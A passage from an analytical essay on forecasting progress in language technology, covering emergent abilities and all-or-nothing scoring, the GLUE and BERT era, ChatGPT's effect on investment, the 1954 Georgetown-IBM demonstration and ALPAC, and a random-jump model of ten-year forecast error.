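Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain, R, is 85 points, and the steps are 5, 10 and 70. Breakthroughness divides R by the median step, which doesn't depend on the size of the largest step, so it is 85/10 = 8.5. Linearity divides R by the root-mean-square step, which the largest step raises to about 41, so it is about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both measures would be 3. Like AI Impacts' measure, breakthroughness compares the total gain with a typical step, but it has no units of time.

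Srivastava and colleagues also noticed that some of the sudden rises disappeared when they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

### The arithmetic of long answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed that observation into a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

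| Tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.4 | 67% |

Accuracy per token rises by 18 points, while the score for whole answers rises from almost zero to two thirds. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 81% adds 0.3 points to the whole-answer score, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15.

The same calculation links these scores to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token and usually falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, the chance of getting that token right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all L tokens right is e^(−Lℓ). For a 20-token answer, cutting the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the score from 2% to 14%, and cutting it to 0.05 raises the score to 37%.

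Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, just like a model that can't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models extra arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance. They also rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct, and on that measure the models improved smoothly with size.

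They then looked at the abilities in BIG-bench that researchers had labelled emergent. More than 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, an exact match with the correct answer or a multiple-choice grade. BIG-bench also has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures per task and about 10 families of models, so a few of the some 88,000 combinations will look abrupt by chance. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough measure.

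Any pass mark can have this effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's score is continuous but the benchmark reports only how often it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a model's scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5, and each new model raises the average by 5 points. As the average rises from 45 to 75, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and 99.9%. Milestones are pass-or-fail by definition, so a forecaster who records only milestones will see sudden changes even when progress is steady.

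The calculation for long answers depends on errors being independent, an assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. If a model instead got every token right in 80% of answers and every token wrong in the rest, its whole-answer score would be 80% instead of 1%. They also don't deny that genuine emergent abilities may exist, but they conclude that some of the reported ones are products of the measure.

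### Evidence that some sudden changes are real

Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong, although its answer is off by 7,000. A smooth rise in partial credit could reflect wrong answers that look more like the right one. They also note that some BIG-bench tasks showed sharp rises even with partial credit, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The translation example is less convincing than it looks, because BLEU scores depend on matching sequences of several words. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that a small change in errors per token can move BLEU sharply.

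A better test uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise even while the model still picks a wrong one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters that were tested repeatedly on 12 sets of questions during training. On eight sets, the models improved steadily from the start as their loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, they did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was about the same for all three sizes. For the exam questions, the probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold.

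This is good evidence against the view that all-or-nothing scoring explains everything. But the scores rose gradually from the threshold, so in the terms used here it marks a change of pace rather than a jump. A forecaster who extended the flat part would still have missed the improvement. A loss of 2.2 also can't serve as a general warning sign, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. An earlier study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), found a similar threshold on six BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness, while scores on twelve tasks with high linearity rose gradually.

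Luck may explain some of the remaining sudden changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of each size to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. They were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on sums of 40. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing. As size increased, the share of successful models grew mostly gradually. Anyone who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a smooth rise or a sudden one, depending on which group each model fell into.

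The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters, after 80 runs of resetting its last layers and retraining it on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, nearly all the versions failed, and at 10% they split into two groups. Above 20%, all of them reached at least roughly the level of guessing. The main obstacle was learning to answer in multiple-choice format, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models acquire knowledge or learn to reason.

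If these results hold for the largest models, the date of a capability milestone would depend less on luck than any one developer's results, and so be easier to predict, because one success is enough to reach the milestone. Suppose models of a certain size have a 20% chance of learning a task. If five developers each train one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

Other researchers have looked for sudden changes inside models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training, including the vocabulary and word lengths in the models' output. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and between models of different sizes. By intervening on a few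 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it uses, the researchers could bring out a capability before it appeared naturally. This suggests that a capability can depend on whether a few components have formed.

A sudden change during training does not by itself count as a jump for a ten-year forecast, because users see only the finished model. The 2026 paper also discusses the hypothesis that models learn thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, which would explain how their average performance can still improve smoothly. This resembles Bernsen's impression that apparent steps forward in speech technology consist of many smaller ones.

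Large collections of models do show smoother progress. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of two sets of publicly available models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp rise in scores as model size increased. However, the models differed in design and training, so sudden changes at different sizes could have cancelled out.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers do not yet know which of the others reflect a real change inside the model.

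### Users who need the whole answer

For many users, the all-or-nothing score is the right one, because a program with one wrong token may not run and a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. For these users, the rise from 1% to 67% in the table of 20-token answers is real, even though accuracy per token improved steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what a measure reveals about mastery of a task, not only about the measure's mathematical form.

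Other users would experience the same improvement differently. An editor who corrects drafts by hand has 4 errors to fix per answer at 80% accuracy per token, 2 at 90%, 1 at 95% and 0.4 at 98%, so the first step saves the most work. Someone who can check answers automatically can keep trying until one is right. If the attempts are independent, this takes an average of 87, 8, 3 and 1.5 attempts at those accuracies. This user also gains most from the first step, even though it raises the whole-answer score to only 12%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on human preferences, and knew of no studies on whether people's own judgements of quality have such thresholds.

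Even the whole-answer score may not jump by much when the jump is measured in years. If the four rows of that table were four successive years, the score would gain 11, 24 and 31 percentage points, and the largest jump would be 24/11 − 1, or slightly more than one year. But suppose the record began three years earlier, with 50%, 60% and 70% of tokens right. The whole-answer score would have been below 0.1% in all three years, and its rise to 1% in the fourth would be a jump of about 26 years on a linear trend, although hardly any user would notice it. On a logarithmic scale there would be no jump. But in each of the early years the model would usually have answered no more than one of 1,000 test questions correctly, so nobody could have fitted the logarithmic trend.

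Premise 1 therefore holds for some measures of language technology and fails for others, and none of this evidence establishes a jump of ten years or more in a measure that people use to follow the field as a whole. When a sudden rise comes from all-or-nothing scoring, a forecaster can extend the smoother measure and convert the result. This doesn't work for tasks like the exams Du and colleagues studied, where even the smoother measures stay at the level of guessing until the threshold. The conversion also magnifies small errors. If a forecaster expects 97% of tokens to be right and the true figure is 99%, they will predict a score of 54% on whole answers of 20 tokens, but the actual score will be 82%.

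## Why reaching a milestone may speed up progress, and when it has not

Premise 2 of the argument against ten-year forecasts is that jumps follow the reaching of milestones. If this is more than coincidence, reaching a milestone must change later work in some way. It may give researchers a method they can use on many other tasks, supply the last part needed for a product, or make a system good enough for people to use, which brings in money and data. Language technology has plausible cases of all three. But the field also began with a much-publicised milestone that was followed by funding without the expected progress.

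### A method that many tasks can share

Before pretraining, a team that wanted a program to recognise paraphrases trained it mainly on examples of paraphrases, and the program was of little use for other tasks. With pretraining, many teams can adapt the same network to their own tasks, so improving that network can raise the scores on all of them.

GLUE, a benchmark that researchers developed in April 2018, recorded such a rise. It averages the scores on nine tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Dynabench* (2021), its makers thought that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", meaning methods that reuse what a network has learned on one task for another. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, list the scores that followed:

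| System | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best early system with no pretraining beyond single words | 63.7 |
| System using ELMo, a pretrained network of an older type | 66.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT, a pretrained transformer | 72.8 |
| Google's BERT, a pretrained transformer that uses the words on both sides | 80.2 |
| Best system in early July 2019 | 88.4 |
| People (crowd workers with brief training) | 87.1 |

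Machines overtook the crowd workers in about fifteen months. By the time of *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human score had fallen to 23rd place in the ranking.

Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks on which their best system scored 71.5 and people 89.8. They expected the gaps to be hard to close and significant progress to require substantive innovations in several areas of machine learning. Within months, as *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) recounts, Google's T5 scored 88.9. By early 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa led with 90.3, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). T5 was another pretrained transformer, so the method that had left little room for improvement on the first benchmark had soon done the same on its harder replacement.

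*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) compared people with the best systems of May 2019. One task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, came with only 2,500 training examples. BERT, tuned on those alone, got 70.1% right. A variant called BigBird, which also learned from a similar task with 393,000 examples, got 85.1%. This is fairly direct evidence that progress on one task can carry over to another.

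The sharing had limits. BERT's average fell by 12 points when Nangia and Bowman tuned it on no more than 500 examples per task, so it still depended on labelled data. BigBird beat the crowd workers on three tasks and trailed them by 1 to 8.5 points on five. It trailed by almost 31 points on the ninth, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if Mark tells Pete lies that end up in Pete's book, and "he should have been more truthful", readers know that "he" is Mark. No system had done better on this task than giving the more common answer every time, which scores 65.1%. Two months later Wang and colleagues reported 90.4%, which they attributed to a trick for generating extra training examples.

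We can't tell from GLUE whether progress sped up, because the benchmark was only months old when BERT appeared and there is no earlier rate for comparison. The scores in the table also rise in steps of 2.8, 6.3, 7.4 and 8.2 points. BERT's step of 7.4 points, which researchers remember as the turning point, is 30% of the total gain.

The milestone is also hard to date. In Quanta Magazine, 19 current and former language researchers describe these years. R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalls that in the summer of 2017 his colleagues discussed whether to look into transformers and concluded that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas thought the idea was interesting but not an immediate breakthrough. BERT came out more than a year later, in October 2018. A forecaster who treated the transformer as a milestone in 2017 would have had to disagree with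 many of the specialists.

### The last missing part

Some products work only when several parts work at once. A voice assistant has to transcribe a request and then work out what the user wants. Suppose that requests are seven words long, that any wrong word ruins the request, and that the assistant correctly interprets 70% of the requests it has transcribed correctly. If errors are independent, its success depends on the word error rate like this:

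| Word error rate | Requests transcribed correctly | Requests fulfilled | Requests fulfilled with perfect understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 15% | 21% |
| 5% | 70% | 49% | 70% |

Better transcription turns a useless product into a mediocre one and makes language understanding more worth working on. Perfect language understanding would add only 6 percentage points at the higher transcription error rate, but 21 at the lower one. A milestone in speech recognition could therefore speed up progress in language understanding by making it the bottleneck and giving companies a reason to improve it.

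Speech recognition shows that reaching a milestone can expose the next bottleneck without providing a way to remove it. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon launched its Echo speaker in 2014, in the decade when neural networks were cutting word error rates in speech recognition. The assistants handled timers and music well but often failed with requests outside a limited range. Companies knew that language understanding was the bottleneck for years before they had a method that could remove it. The large gains at the end of the decade came from pretraining on written text, and probably owed little to voice assistants.

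Forecasters can also easily misjudge which part is missing. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) considered what it would take to open commercial centres where a computer drafted translations and a person corrected them. The first item on his list was a machine that could read print. He estimated that typing Russian text into a computer cost about half a cent a word, and that a print reader might do it for a twentieth of a cent. Since human translators charged one to three cents a word, he thought the difference could be decisive. *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) later examined the US Air Force's translation operation, which worked in roughly this way. Typing was a very minor part of the cost, and much of the money went on assembling the finished translations with their figures and equations. A print reader would therefore have changed little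 in machine translation, even though it would have been an impressive milestone in its own field.

### A system good enough to use

Public adoption of a system is a milestone that may speed up progress. When a system becomes useful to the public, its users pay for it and show what they want from it. The developer can use the money and this information to build a better system, which attracts more users, and investors and rivals enter the field too.

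OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since June 2020, mainly to developers who paid to build on it, and by early 2021 it counted tens of thousands of them. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on a free web page and reportedly had 100 million users within months. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since each developer's product had its own users, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Investment also rose. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it announced a further investment, which news reports put at $10 billion.

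Researchers told Quanta Magazine how quickly people changed what they worked on after ChatGPT's launch. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says many of the problems his colleagues were studying disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week after the launch, people asked whether it would be the last conference of its kind. Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, recalls her manager saying that the company had dismissed some of its research team and that those who remained would either pretrain models or train them to follow instructions. Other researchers appeared on television or testified before Congress.

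According to the doctoral student Liam Dugan, when the same conference met a year later, there seemed to be more people than good research ideas. This is a reason to doubt that extra people and money speed up progress in proportion. A second reason is arithmetical. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, and that compute grows tenfold every two years. The score then rises by 5 points a year. If new investment pays for ten times as much compute all at once, and growth then returns to its old rate, the score gains an extra 10 points, equal to two years of progress, and goes back to rising by 5 a year. To keep the score rising by 10 a year, investment would have to keep growing faster than before, so that compute grew tenfold every year.

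Investment also takes time to have an effect, because companies must first build data centres and train models. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it struck many users as a great advance on ChatGPT. But OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success cannot have paid for that training.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day.

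The Georgetown-IBM program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Number codes in the dictionary determined which rule applied. Under each rule, the program checked the codes of a neighbouring item and then chose between the two equivalents, left a word out, or reversed the order of two words. For example, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or the one for "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending *-a* followed and "coal" if *-ya* followed.

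Most of the sixty or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil". About twenty covered other subjects, including law and military affairs, and these were the ones that impressed the journalists. Hutchins concludes that the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences. None of the sixty or so sentences contained a negative or a question, or had more than one clause. The chemistry part would have worked with a larger dictionary, but only for sentences that followed the same patterns.

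Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told reporters that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three. One newspaper also reported an estimate, possibly his, that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 dictionary entries. At one rule for every 200 words, each rule would have to cover almost five times as many words. But larger vocabularies brought more words with several meanings and more kinds of sentence.

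The demonstration did attract money, as Dostert had intended, but Georgetown received no official support until June 1956. By then a Soviet team had built a similar prototype, which seems to have persuaded the Americans to fund the work. ALPAC lists a first grant of $100,000, of which $65,000 came from the CIA. More than twenty researchers joined the project, studied the 1954 codes for a few months, and abandoned the approach.

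Bar-Hillel estimated that the equivalent of about three people worked full-time on machine translation worldwide in 1952, at a cost of about $10,000 a year. By 1958, 200 to 250 people worked on it and annual spending had reached $3 million, about 300 times as much. The extra money did not turn a milestone into faster progress, which suggests that funding alone is not enough to do so.

### Bar-Hillel's argument and the ALPAC report

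Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University believed that in 1952 he had been the only person spending more than half his working time on machine translation. Even before the demonstration, Bar-Hillel (1953) had written that highly accurate, fully automatic translation seemed out of the question in the near future. In late 1958 he visited almost all the major American research centres and found that many people still expected a working system very soon. They had solved many problems quickly, he wrote, but these were the simplest ones.

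His best-known argument is in an appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers pick the enclosure because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing tool. Grammar and a list of neighbouring words aren't enough to work this out. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" has a different meaning in each.

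Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, and that even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

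Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success was so misleading. The words of a 20-word Russian sentence might allow tens of thousands of combinations of English meanings. Suppose a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four. Only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the original number and seems almost finished. But a fifth of the words are still ambiguous, and those are the difficult ones. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last 20% of a job takes a quarter of the effort of the first 80%.

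Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a small but growing minority who were quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators. He was right about the 1960s but wrong to say "never". Today's language models handle the box-and-pen example correctly. They acquired the necessary knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, which nobody in 1960 had the data or computers to attempt. Still, he had identified a real obstacle. GLUE's pronoun task, which took machines the longest to master, requires the same kind of everyday knowledge, and they made no real progress on it until 2019.

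The US government set up ALPAC in 1964 to advise the agencies funding the research. The committee found that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In a 1965 test with physics texts, people who read raw machine translations were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after editors corrected the output, readers were 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower. Edited machine translation also cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33.

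There was little demand for an alternative to human translators. The government employment office in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. ALPAC concluded that the prospect of better practical translation did not justify funding the research, although it supported computational linguistics as a science.

ALPAC also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside output from four newer systems and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, rightly objects that this was unfair, because the old program had been built for a restricted set of sentences, while the newer systems were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. The comparison also suggests that the quality of the 1954 output was a poor guide to the difficulty of general translation.

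ALPAC credited the decade of work with advances in linguistics and programming. It also praised a more modest use of computers at a German military translation agency, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In an experiment, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average than those who had it. Both ALPAC and Bar-Hillel thought that combining human and machine work in this way had better prospects than full automation.

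### Cause or marker

American funding for machine translation was already falling before the ALPAC report appeared. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, three other university projects ended between 1962 and 1964, and the Air Force's spending fell from $2.0 million in the 1964 budget year to $0.7 million in 1965. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. It probably made the cuts deeper and longer, but people also remember it as having started them.

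Milestones may get credit for progress they didn't cause. If a technology is improving steadily and someone announces when it passes a round number, rapid progress will follow the announcement, but it would have happened anyway. A forecaster who has fitted a trend to a good underlying measure needs to correct it after a milestone only if reaching the milestone causes further progress. In that case, the trend line will be too low from then on.

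ChatGPT seems to have been more a marker of progress in capability than a cause of it. For many of the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, the shock had come with GPT-3 more than two years earlier. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and realised that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, found that the everyday knowledge she could get out of GPT-2 was close to useless, whereas about two thirds of what she got from GPT-3 was good. News reports had also described investment talks between Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch.

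BERT is a harder case. Sam Bowman, who helped run GLUE and checked the submitted results, noticed that more and more submissions were "old or simple ideas scaled up". Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen points out that learning from a large amount of text and reusing the result goes back to the word-level methods of 2013. On this view, BERT continued an existing trend toward larger models and more data. Wang and colleagues credit the progress on GLUE to larger models, more computing power and more data, as well as to new designs, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

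Several kinds of evidence could separate cause from marker:

- **Timing.** If a milestone only marks progress, the pace should already be rising beforehand. Checking this requires a measure with several years of data on each side, which GLUE does not have.
- **Unaffected areas.** Researchers could compare languages that had a pretrained model in 2019 with similar languages that didn't. If both improved equally fast, pretraining was not the cause.
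- **Controlled experiments.** A team can train an old and a new type of network with the same text and the same amount of compute. The difference in their scores is the contribution of the design alone.
- **Spending decisions.** For a milestone like ChatGPT, the relevant systems are those that developers would not have started, or would have made smaller, without the money that came after it.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what investors would have done if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The launch very likely caused a large part of the later investment, since the public response gave investors information they had lacked. Whether it also caused faster progress in capability depends on how much that investment sped up the work, and a rise in benchmark scores after 2022 is not enough to determine this. As of 2026, AI systems also do some of the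 research themselves, which further complicates the question.

### What the milestones with faster progress had in common

The most important difference between 1954 and 2018 is who chose the test. The Georgetown team picked its own sentences and wrote dictionary entries to suit them. GLUE's test answers were kept private, so a high score meant that a system could handle examples its developers had not prepared for. GPT-3 passed a less formal test of this kind when sceptics tried their own questions on it. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his colleagues that it was a party trick, and had to admit that it was much more.

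The methods also differed in how much they improved when scaled up. After BERT, researchers could make a model larger, train it on more text, and usually expect it to improve. The Georgetown researchers couldn't get a general translator by adding entries to the 1954 dictionary, and they gave up the method within months of receiving money to develop it. Funding speeds up progress only when people know how to spend it, and in the late 1950s the Georgetown researchers were still looking for an approach. Dostert let four groups there compete with different ones.

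A milestone is also more likely to speed up progress if it removes the main obstacle. Pretraining supplied some of the everyday knowledge that earlier systems had lacked. The six rules of 1954 only avoided the need for that knowledge, and a print reader would have solved a problem that accounted for little of the cost.

Finally, how long funding lasts depends partly on who provides it. Machine translation in the 1950s relied on a few government agencies that were paying for a future result and could all lose patience at about the same time. ChatGPT's users can lose interest too, but they came because it was already useful to them, so they don't need a forecast to come true to stay.

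These differences come from a few famous cases whose outcomes are known, so they are untested hypotheses. There may be forgotten demonstrations that had all these advantages and led to no further progress. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that reaching a milestone reliably speeds up progress. The evidence that a milestone can do so is strongest for shared methods such as pretraining.

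A forecaster can check two of the conditions soon after an announcement, by having outsiders supply the test material and by testing whether a version with several times the data or vocabulary does better. Both checks were possible in 1954. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, wrote in a statement published with the committee's report that small-scale experiments with language had proved "seriously deceptive". He recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research at four or five centres, each large enough to work with realistic grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

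## Why ten years is harder than two

Premise 3 is that nobody can foresee when researchers will reach the next milestone, and premise 4 is that ten years is long enough for at least one jump. Jumps would add little error to a forecast if people could foresee their timing. A small model shows how much error the two premises imply together, and when they imply very little.

### A model with random jumps

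This model measures progress in units of one ordinary year's progress, as AI Impacts does when it measures jumps. Between jumps, the technology advances by one unit a year. Jumps arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and each adds J units at once. A jump is equally likely in any month, however long ago the last one was, so a forecaster can't predict when the next one will come, which is the strictest form of premise 3.

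Over T years there are λT jumps on average, and the actual number has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of √(λT). The chance of at least one jump is 1 − e^(−λT), as in the earlier calculation for ten years. The progress that the jumps add is given by

average progress from jumps = λTJ

standard deviation of that progress = J√(λT)

Suppose that a jump comes every five years on average (λ = 0.2) and is worth four years of ordinary progress (J = 4).

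| Horizon | Chance of at least one jump | Average progress from jumps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 33% | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 years | 63% | 4 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 years | 86% | 8 years | 5.7 years |

A forecaster who ignores jumps will be exactly right about the next two years 67% of the time. Over ten years the same forecaster will be right only 14% of the time, and will predict 8 years too little progress on average. Adding those 8 years raises the forecast to 18 years of progress and removes the bias, but in 95% of decades the actual figure will still be anywhere between 10 years (no jumps) and 26 (four jumps).

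Relative to the expected progress, though, the ten-year forecast is more precise. Its standard deviation is 31% of that progress, compared with 70% for the two-year forecast, because fast and slow years partly cancel out. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the average pace over a decade and still be off by several years about where the technology will be at the end of it.

That confidence depends on knowing λ and J, and a forecaster has to estimate them from a record that may contain only one or two jumps. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), analysed the same problem for technologies whose costs follow a trend with random yearly fluctuations. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, then

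average squared error after T years = K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term comes from future fluctuations. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further the forecaster extends the line. The same formula applies to the jump model, with K = J√λ, about 1.8 years. With a ten-year record, the typical error is 2.8 years at a horizon of two years and 8.0 years at a horizon of ten. Not knowing the true trend adds little to the two-year error in the table but about 40% to the ten-year error.

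According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Farmer and Lafond applied a version of their model to historical data on 53 technologies. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared it with a method that also uses a product's total past production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so most of the error seems to come from the technologies themselves, and a better curve would not remove it.

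### Fifty small jumps instead of two large ones

The main objection is that progress may come in many small steps, as Bernsen describes. Suppose that 50 jumps arrive in an average decade and each is worth 0.16 years. They add the same 8 years of progress, but the standard deviation is 0.16 × √50, or 1.1 years. In 95% of decades, total progress will be between about 16 and 20 years, so a trend line will forecast it well.

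With jumps this frequent, at least one in ten years is practically certain, so premise 4 holds and the conclusion still fails.

The calculation assumes that the small jumps are independent, but pretraining raised scores on many language tasks at about the same time. Suppose that small jumps come only in bundles of 25, each produced by a new method that many tasks can share. A bundle is worth 25 × 0.16 = 4 years, and an average decade has two. This is the original model again, with its standard deviation of 5.7 years.

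Even loose connections between areas of research widen the spread. Suppose 50 areas each expect one small jump a decade, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation is then 1.1 × √(1 + 49ρ) years. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice by comparing any two areas, raises it to 2.7 years, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.7.

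Funding can link progress in areas that have no method in common. In the 1960s, for example, several American machine translation projects lost their funding within a few years. Suppose funding is equally likely to be generous or poor for the whole period, with 75 small jumps a decade if it is generous and 25 if it is poor. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 4.2 years over ten years, instead of 1.1, and 0.9 years over two. The ten-year error is therefore more than four times the two-year error, compared with a little more than twice when jumps are independent, because the same good or bad conditions last throughout.

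Dependence can occasionally make progress steadier. If several groups pursue the same gain by different routes, another group can still make it when one fails, so the date of the first success varies less than any one group's date. This may be why speech recognition accuracy can improve more smoothly than any particular method does. But the field's most important methods have been shared, so a forecaster should expect a spread well above 1.1 years even if most individual improvements are small.

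### Foreseeing changes of method

The model assumes that nobody can see a jump coming. The main testimony for this in language technology comes from Serrano and colleagues, who recall that most researchers did not foresee the adoption of neural networks or of transformers and pretraining. They add that, to long-time observers of the field, a significant shift every few years seems to be one of the few certainties. The shift may be in the problems researchers study, the resources they use or how they build models, and it need not follow from what dominated before. This is close to the random-jump model, in which the forecaster knows the rate of jumps but not their dates. Serrano and colleagues also expect prediction to become harder as more people with more varied backgrounds enter the field.

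Three researchers' memories can't replace a record of dated forecasts, because people who look back on a surprise may forget the colleagues who expected it. A Metaculus question provides a partial check. Barnett posted *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) in July 2020, the month after OpenAI began offering GPT-3. The question was about language modelling in December 2025. In October 2024, 61 forecasters put the chance at 85%. The figure was 87% in January 2025 and 94% that November.

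Around the end of 2025, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* described transformers as still the standard, with alternatives such as text diffusion models and hybrid designs beginning to appear. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that checked the top ten models on every major benchmark and found only transformers.

But forecasts made in the last fourteen months of a five-year question are evidence only about short-term prediction. Even one year ahead, forecasts differed. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 68% in December 2024, well below the Metaculus figure a month later.

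A second question on Metaculus asks whether transformers will lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and in October 2024 forecasters put the chance at 72%. The two questions differ somewhat in wording, but 85% over fourteen months and 72% over twenty-seven both imply a yearly risk of about 13% that transformers would lose their lead. If that risk stayed constant, their chance of still leading after ten years would be only about 25%. But by November 2025, with more than a year to go, the forecast for 2027 had risen to 98%, which implies a yearly risk of just under 2% and a chance of more than 80% over ten years. Because the implied yearly risk changed so much in thirteen months, neither ten-year figure is reliable.

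The history of the field fits the higher risk better. A forecaster who predicted every January since 2006 that the leading type of language system would still lead a year later would have been wrong about two times, when neural networks and then transformers took over. The same prediction made ten years ahead would have been wrong every time from 2006 to 2016.

Part of the advantage comes from how people word the questions. "Transformers will still lead" is true in any future without a successful rival, whereas a prediction that they will be replaced is true only if the date, and often the successor, is also right. The term "transformer-derived" also covers many changes in design. Dubach reports that more than 60% of the leading models released in 2025 used a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion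 parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. On Manifold, traders asked whether Mamba, a newer type of network, would count as a transformer.

A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2020 that transformers would last could still have been badly wrong about what they would be able to do, since GPT-3 and the agents of 2025 were both built on transformers.

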